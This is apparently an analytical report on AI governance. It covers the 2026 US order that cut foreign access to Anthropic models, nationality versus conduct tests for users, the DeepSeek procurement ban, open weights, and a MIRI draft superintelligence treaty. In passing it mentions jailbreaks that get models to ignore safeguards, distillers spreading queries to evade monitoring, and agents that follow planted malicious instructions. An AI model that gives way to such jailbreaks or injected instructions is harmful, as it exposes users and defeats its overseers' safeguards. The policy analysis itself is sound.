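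Selected access leaves out nearly everyone, including small utilities and hospitals that attackers may target. It is easier to police than a public service because the provider has few users to watch, but each approved organisation has its own staff and contractors. In April Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems.

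### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the more capable Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", and officials applied the same idea to using a model on American servers.

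Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The targeted rule thus became a universal ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

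Nationality also had little to do with the danger. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Americans can use jailbreaks as easily as foreigners can. The government had reason to fear foreign intelligence services more than ordinary criminals, but those services could recruit or impersonate Americans. The wording may reflect the legal tool officials had, since export law deals mainly with transfers to foreigners.

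The order affected allies most, because China was already outside Anthropic's supported regions. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some early testers of Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The order was meant to protect security, but ENISA helps defend allied networks. In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) described "shockwaves" through the technology industry. By 24 June, the US government faced a lawsuit over the restriction (Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*).

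The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Officials had replaced a rule based on who the users were with conditions on what the developer did. Those conditions could protect against a jailbreak by anyone, and they gave Anthropic a way to end the ban, while foreign users had been given no way to end it.

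The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Limiting access this way avoids checking millions of passports, but excluded allies then need to know who does the vetting and by what standard.

### Judging users by what they do

Providers can instead ask users to prove who they are, state what they want the model for, and keep a clean record. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using some advanced models. Each organisation must submit a person's government identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it hard to open thousands of accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI began giving people who verified their identity easier access to its models for defensive security work.

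Identity checks are not fully neutral, because OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list. They also confirm a user's name but not their intentions. They help mainly by letting providers keep banned users from returning and by giving investigators someone to question.

A provider can also test each request. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass some requests to a weaker model, whoever sent them. This restricts Chinese and American users equally and still lets both get help with a spreadsheet. Its mistakes affect people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security researchers. They could reasonably ask for an exemption, which would require the provider to keep a list of trusted researchers.

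Status and conduct tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people who will misuse it. A status test that bars accounts based on ownership removes 300 of the dangerous accounts and 49,700 harmless ones. A conduct test that monitors how accounts are used catches 900 of the dangerous accounts and wrongly closes about 1,000 harmless ones.

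| | Ownership bar | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous accounts closed | 300 | 900 |
| Dangerous accounts missed | 700 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts closed | 49,700 | 999 |

Monitoring that caught only 30 percent of the dangerous accounts would catch as many as the ownership bar does, while closing about a fiftieth as many harmless accounts. Distillers try to lower the detection rate by spreading their queries over many accounts so that each looks ordinary.

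The advantage of the ownership bar is that it acts before the first query, while monitoring acts after some misuse has happened. Someone distilling a model needs very many answers, so catching them halfway still prevents much of the harm. But someone who lacks one step in making a pathogen may need only one answer, so for such dangers a provider has to filter requests or withhold the capability from everyone it has not vetted.

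Monitoring also has a drawback not shown in the table, which is that the provider's systems must inspect everyone's queries. A French defence firm might prefer a clear ban to a service that gives an American company a record of its work. Still, a conduct test gives allies less reason for resentment than a nationality test, because their citizens can pass it.

### An order against DeepSeek

Governments also restrict the use of foreign models at home. On 20 October 2026 the US government published an order from the Department of Homeland Security telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and to remove those they had. The order covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology but does not apply to private companies or individuals (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*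 (2026)). It applies to 102 agencies, and no public record shows that any of them was using DeepSeek in its operations (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026)).

China's commerce ministry called the order "discriminatory" and described it as a move against Chinese AI companies in general (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Several Chinese retaliation laws also use the word "discriminatory". The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, though, so agencies could still buy from Alibaba or Moonshot AI without breaching it.

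This narrow target is hard to defend on the order's own reasoning. Bot Mutiny lists the grounds for the order: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems, and the models might contain malware or other weaknesses. The concern about Chinese law applies equally to DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, so the order is underinclusive. It is also overbroad, because an agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own disconnected server sends nothing to China.

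A model can have hidden weaknesses whatever server it runs on, but officials can test every model for weaknesses. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A purchasing rule could set a maximum failure rate on such a test. DeepSeek's model would probably have exceeded that limit, and so would any American model that was equally easy to hijack.

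The order lets agencies ask for exceptions, but only within 60 days of its issue. Officials dated it 24 July and published it almost three months later. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, before the public knew the order existed.

South Korea used both targeted and neutral rules against DeepSeek in February 2025. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service by name on their computers. Its privacy regulator, applying a general data protection law, had new downloads of the app suspended until DeepSeek improved its privacy practices, and downloads resumed in April.

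China's own rule on chatbots is neutrally worded. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators. The authorities have approved hundreds of Chinese services but none of the leading American chatbots. American companies mostly don't apply, because they have chosen not to offer their services in China. Their absence therefore does not prove discrimination, though it weakens Beijing's complaint that Washington treats foreign AI unequally.

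### When the weights are already out

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which makes a ban on specific developers or models difficult to carry out. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that third-party products built on DeepSeek are hard for agencies to trace. A supplier may not know which model its own supplier used.

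It is also unclear which models count as DeepSeek's. In January 2025 the company released smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model. The Llama versions combine an American design and starting weights with Chinese training data. If an American start-up repeated the process and published the result under a new name, an official could not tell from the product's label that a Chinese model had been involved.

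Open weights also limit what American providers can achieve by excluding people. A Chinese company that loses its Claude account can download Qwen, and so can a criminal whom OpenAI has banned for misuse. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a version of Qwen on his laptop in November 2026. When a model runs locally, no provider can close the user's account or see the requests.

Downloadable models let people avoid neutral rules as easily as targeted ones. If the United States required every provider to check its users' identities, the rule would treat everyone alike, but people with something to hide would be the most likely to switch to a downloaded model. The checks would then mostly burden harmless users.

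The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so restricting a closed model still delays wider access to its capabilities. Anthropic gave the organisations it chose a two-month head start between Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. The delay is useful only if those organisations repair their systems during it, and a permanent restriction on the same capability stops being useful once an open model catches up.

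The largest open models still need expensive servers, so many people use them through cloud companies. A government can require those companies to screen requests and record misuse, whichever model they host and wherever its developer is based. The rule would miss users who own enough hardware to run the models themselves, but it would reach many who don't. Regulators also wouldn't need to trace which earlier models a model was built from.

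A rule on model weights has to apply before the developer publishes them. It could require every developer to test new models for dangerous abilities and withhold the weights of any model that fails. The United States could impose this rule on Meta or OpenAI, but a Chinese developer would have to follow it only if China adopted it too.

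## How would an international AI agreement handle named states and outsiders?

No treaty yet limits AI chips, training runs or model weights. The United States and China, which lead in AI, have agreed to discuss its dangers and to warn each other of serious incidents. Researchers at an American institute have drafted a treaty that would cap AI training everywhere, name those two countries and give them special powers, and deny chips to any state that stays out.

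### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. By 26 September the two governments had announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both made the same promises, and neither named the other as a danger.

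The two announcements still differed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American one as promising the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese one as promising it "in" November. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

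Nobody has published rules for the channel. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it, and in mid-November the public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested how to fill these gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. Without such terms, each side can decide for itself whether it has anything to report.

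On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but records no agreement on military use. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

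Neither government appears to have published the results of a separate November session. Caixin's 24 November column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such a rule would be based on companies' conduct and could apply to both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

A binding treaty on AI exists, but it covers a different problem. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Its parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention names no state, and countries outside Europe may join. The United States has signed it, and China took no part in writing it. It sets no limit on computing power, excludes national defence, and lets governments exempt what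 they do to protect national security.

### Equal limits, two named inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published the fullest draft of a stricter treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, because they think it could kill everyone. Their limits depend on how many arithmetic operations go into training a model:

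| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

These limits are neutral and strict. The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times the permitted amount. The draft also requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in a declared building open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer would therefore struggle to break the ban with an undeclared cluster below the limit.

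The limit on clusters covers far more owners than the American chip rule of November 2026. The draft's limit of sixteen H100s is a TPP of about 253,000, and the American threshold of 12,000,000 is some 47 times as high. Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips exceed the draft's limit. The draft's technical body could raise the limit as chips improve, but it is meant to stay low enough that nobody can train a dangerous model in secret.

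The names appear in the draft's system of government. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, appoints the head of the technical body, can veto its decisions and approves surprise inspections. Suppose that a Danish university wants to train a language model with 10²³ operations:

1. Denmark reports the run to the technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the operations.
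2. Inspectors check that the university uses only training methods on an approved list.
3. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must each approve in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
4. The technical body can monitor the training, ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

An American company would face the same four steps, so the rule treats the two leading powers alike. But Denmark would have no inspector who could refuse a run in Texas. A clause that names a state usually restricts it, but this one gives the two states it names power over everyone else.

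Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who matters most in AI, and they want as few governments as possible to be able to hold up a change. Each of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members can veto changes to its lists, whereas this council would start with two members. The head of the technical body could also tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it, so either could restore the old limit by not approving the change. Only the council's members would fund the budget.

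The MIRI draft's commentary compares the council to the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members, and the agency's whole membership elects 22 of them. Most of the board's decisions need only a majority, while the council's proactive decisions require consensus. On its own, the article that sets up the council would let the United States block a surprise inspection in Texas and China block one in Guizhou. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other's violations, and the draft allows for and protects this intelligence gathering.

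### What latecomers and outsiders lose

Countries could keep using models trained before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025, and many of their developers had already released the weights. OpenAI could keep selling access to its old models, but an Indian company without a comparable model could never train one under the treaty. India would find this familiar, because the NPT's cutoff date for nuclear tests shut it out in the same way.

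The comparison is imperfect because Indian companies could download Chinese or American open models, whereas nobody gave India nuclear weapons. The leading states would also give up more future progress than others, and the draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead. The exemption for existing models looks riskier now than in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that running them would do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They accept that once a model can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training.

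The agreement would restrict access to hardware for states that stay out. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Under Article VI, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. They would also need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in ordinary smartphones. A poor country that had not joined, perhaps because its parliament was slow, could have its phone imports delayed while sellers waited for permits.

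Non-parties could still rent AI chips located in member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips. The American rule of November 2026, by contrast, restricts what Chinese companies may rent. Scher and colleagues hold back a ban on remote access as a possible later measure. They see the hardware rule partly as an incentive to join, since member states can have chips if they accept supervision.

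Under the draft, members promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-party states, including states that manage without those chips. The parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Article XII calls the strongest steps "Protective Actions", and the commentary mentions disabling the chips of a member that keeps breaking the rules. Members would first use a dispute process to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions. Nobody would have to prove a project's purpose, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence.

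A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined it, so members acting against an outsider would need another legal basis, such as self-defence or an order from the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues reason that one superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, as a large nuclear war would. If they are right, a state's refusal to sign does not justify letting it continue developing one. But a government that doubts the danger would see two powerful states enforcing a limit it never accepted.

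### The outsider that makes the chips

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China would not let it sign a treaty as a state. Under the draft's definitions, Taiwan could then become a non-party, cut off from the machines and chips that the agreement's members depend on. Scher and colleagues suggest the arrangement already used for nuclear material, which would make Taiwan an exception to the general rule on non-parties from the start. Taiwan is not in the NPT but considers itself bound by it, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

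The Netherlands would have a different problem, because each sale of chip-making equipment needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, even when both buyer and seller are members. Trade in AI chips between members, by contrast, is presumed to be approved. The Dutch company ASML could not sell a machine to a factory in Germany if either Washington or Beijing objected. The United States could keep denying such machines to China, and China could hold up machines for American factories in return. The council is supposed to judge only whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty, but no outside body would check its reasons.

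The draft allows the council to grow and mentions states with "specific leverage" over AI. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have that leverage because their companies supply, respectively, the most advanced chip-printing machines, much of the fast memory and most of the processors used for AI. Kenya and Peru do not, although their citizens would also suffer in any AI catastrophe.

### Certifying countries instead

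Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more neutral way to treat outsiders in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of AI met agreed standards, leaving each government to police its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification.

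Certification would list countries by criteria, and the proposal cites the FATF as one of its models. A country would know what it had to do to qualify, and it could lose its certificate if it stopped enforcing its laws. Under MIRI's draft, access to chips depends on joining and then accepting supervision. Certification would instead depend on the quality of a country's regulation, so a member with bad regulation would not qualify.

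Like the FATF's ratings, certification would probably favour wealthy governments. A careful company would suffer if its government failed certification. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an uncertified country's AI had helped to design an imported shoe. The great powers would find the plan easier to accept because it covers only civilian AI, but their armies could go on building the systems that other states most fear.

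### What other governments want

Most governments have had little say in international AI governance. In 2024 the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI compared seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich democracies, belonged to every one of them, and 118, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none.

Many of those governments would rather work through the UN, where each has a vote. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. The next month the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue open to all member states. China also favours the UN, even while it negotiates with Washington. When asked in September 2026 whether the bilateral dialogue was enough, its foreign ministry said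 the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States has rejected any centralised international control of AI.

These positions show that governments want to be included, but not that they would admit inspectors, because neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose a limit on anyone. Beijing also risks little by supporting the UN while it continues to talk directly with Washington. A government with no AI industry might support strict limits, since it would give up little, and still object to an American and a Chinese official deciding whether its universities may train a model.

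### One inspection clause, five ways

The chip clause in the first section restricted exports, so its drafters could aim it at a state that had not agreed to it. An inspection clause needs the consent of the state that opens its doors. Suppose that the parties want inspectors in every data centre with more computing power than 10,000 H100s, about the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find. In today's hardware that is roughly 1,100 Rubin chips. The same five forms give these clauses:

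| Draft | Wording |
|---|---|
| Named state | State A shall admit inspectors to every large data centre on its territory. |
| Annex | Each state in Annex 1 shall admit inspectors to every large data centre on its territory. |
| Status test | Each party under an arms embargo shall admit inspectors to every large data centre on its territory. |
| Conduct test | Each party that has failed to declare a large data centre shall admit inspectors to all of them. |
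| Universal | Each party shall admit inspectors to every large data centre on its territory. |

An international AI agreement might have to handle four situations. In the first, a small party hosts a data centre for a company from State A. In the second, a state outside the agreement has no AI chips. In the third, a party declares all its data centres except one, which it hides on an army base. In the fourth, a company moves its chips from State A to another party.

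| Draft | Small host | Outsider without chips | Party that cheats | Company that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named state | No inspection | Not bound | Inspection only if it is State A | Escapes |
| Annex | Inspection only if listed | Not bound | Inspection once the parties list it | Escapes until the parties list the new host |
| Status test | No inspection | Not bound | Inspection only if someone embargoes it | Escapes to a state without an embargo |
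| Conduct test | No inspection while it declares the site | Not bound | Inspection once someone finds the hidden site | Escapes if the new host declares the site |
| Universal | Inspection | Not bound | Inspectors see the declared sites and miss the hidden one | Inspection at the new site |

The first four drafts let State A's company avoid inspectors by building data centres in a small host state, unless the host itself gets into trouble. The parties could extend the named-state draft to every data centre that State A's companies own, but the host would then have to open buildings on its territory to inspectors because of the owner's nationality. Under the universal draft, it opens them because every state does. The host may know little about what runs inside, so it should make the building permit conditional on the company keeping records and admitting inspectors. It would also need protection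 for customers' secrets. The MIRI draft, for example, lets inspectors examine training data under supervision but forbids them to take storage devices away.

None of the drafts binds the outsider, and it has nothing to inspect, but the parties must decide whether it should be able to buy chips. If they refuse all sales, as MIRI's draft presumes they will, they restrict a state that poses no danger in order to make it join. A milder measure would allow sales below the inspection threshold and, like the Montreal Protocol, exempt outsiders that follow the rules without joining. As with any minimum quantity, the parties would have to add up each country's purchases.

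Even the universal draft fails against a member that cheats at a hidden site, since inspectors who visit only declared sites will find them in order. The conduct test would cover the cheating, but only once somebody discovered the site. An annex works only if the accused state cannot veto its own listing, a problem the Wassenaar Arrangement has with Russia. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better procedure for surprise inspections. When one member requests an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within twelve hours to stop it, and neither of the two states can vote. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would let the inspectors in.

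These drafts apply based on where the building that houses the chips is, so a company could not escape them by moving its headquarters to Singapore. It could escape every draft except the universal one by shipping the chips abroad. MIRI's draft requires a government to give 14 days' notice before chips move and wait for approval, a safeguard that could be added to any of the other drafts.

A clause that combined the strongest parts might look like this:

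1. Each party shall declare every large data centre on its territory and admit inspectors to it, whoever owns it.
2. Any party may request an inspection of an undeclared site. The inspection shall go ahead unless three-quarters of the other parties, leaving out the two concerned, vote within twelve hours to stop it.
3. If a party refuses an inspection, the inspectors shall publish its name and their reasons, and the other parties shall stop exporting AI chips to it. Exports shall resume once the inspectors have completed the visit.
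4. A state outside the agreement may buy chips for a large data centre if it accepts the first two paragraphs.

The clause names a state only after a refusal that everyone can check. It would also need a special arrangement for military sites. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive facilities, such as automatic monitoring instead of foreign visitors, and its commentary concedes that other parties might find this difference unfair. That objection would be reasonable, because countries with large armies would have the most buildings to shield.

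The penalty in the third paragraph would be severe for Denmark, which buys all its AI chips abroad, and mild for a country that can make its own. China produces some AI chips and is working to produce more, so a threat to stop exports will weaken as its factories improve. Enforcing the penalty against the United States would depend on Taiwan withholding chips, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.
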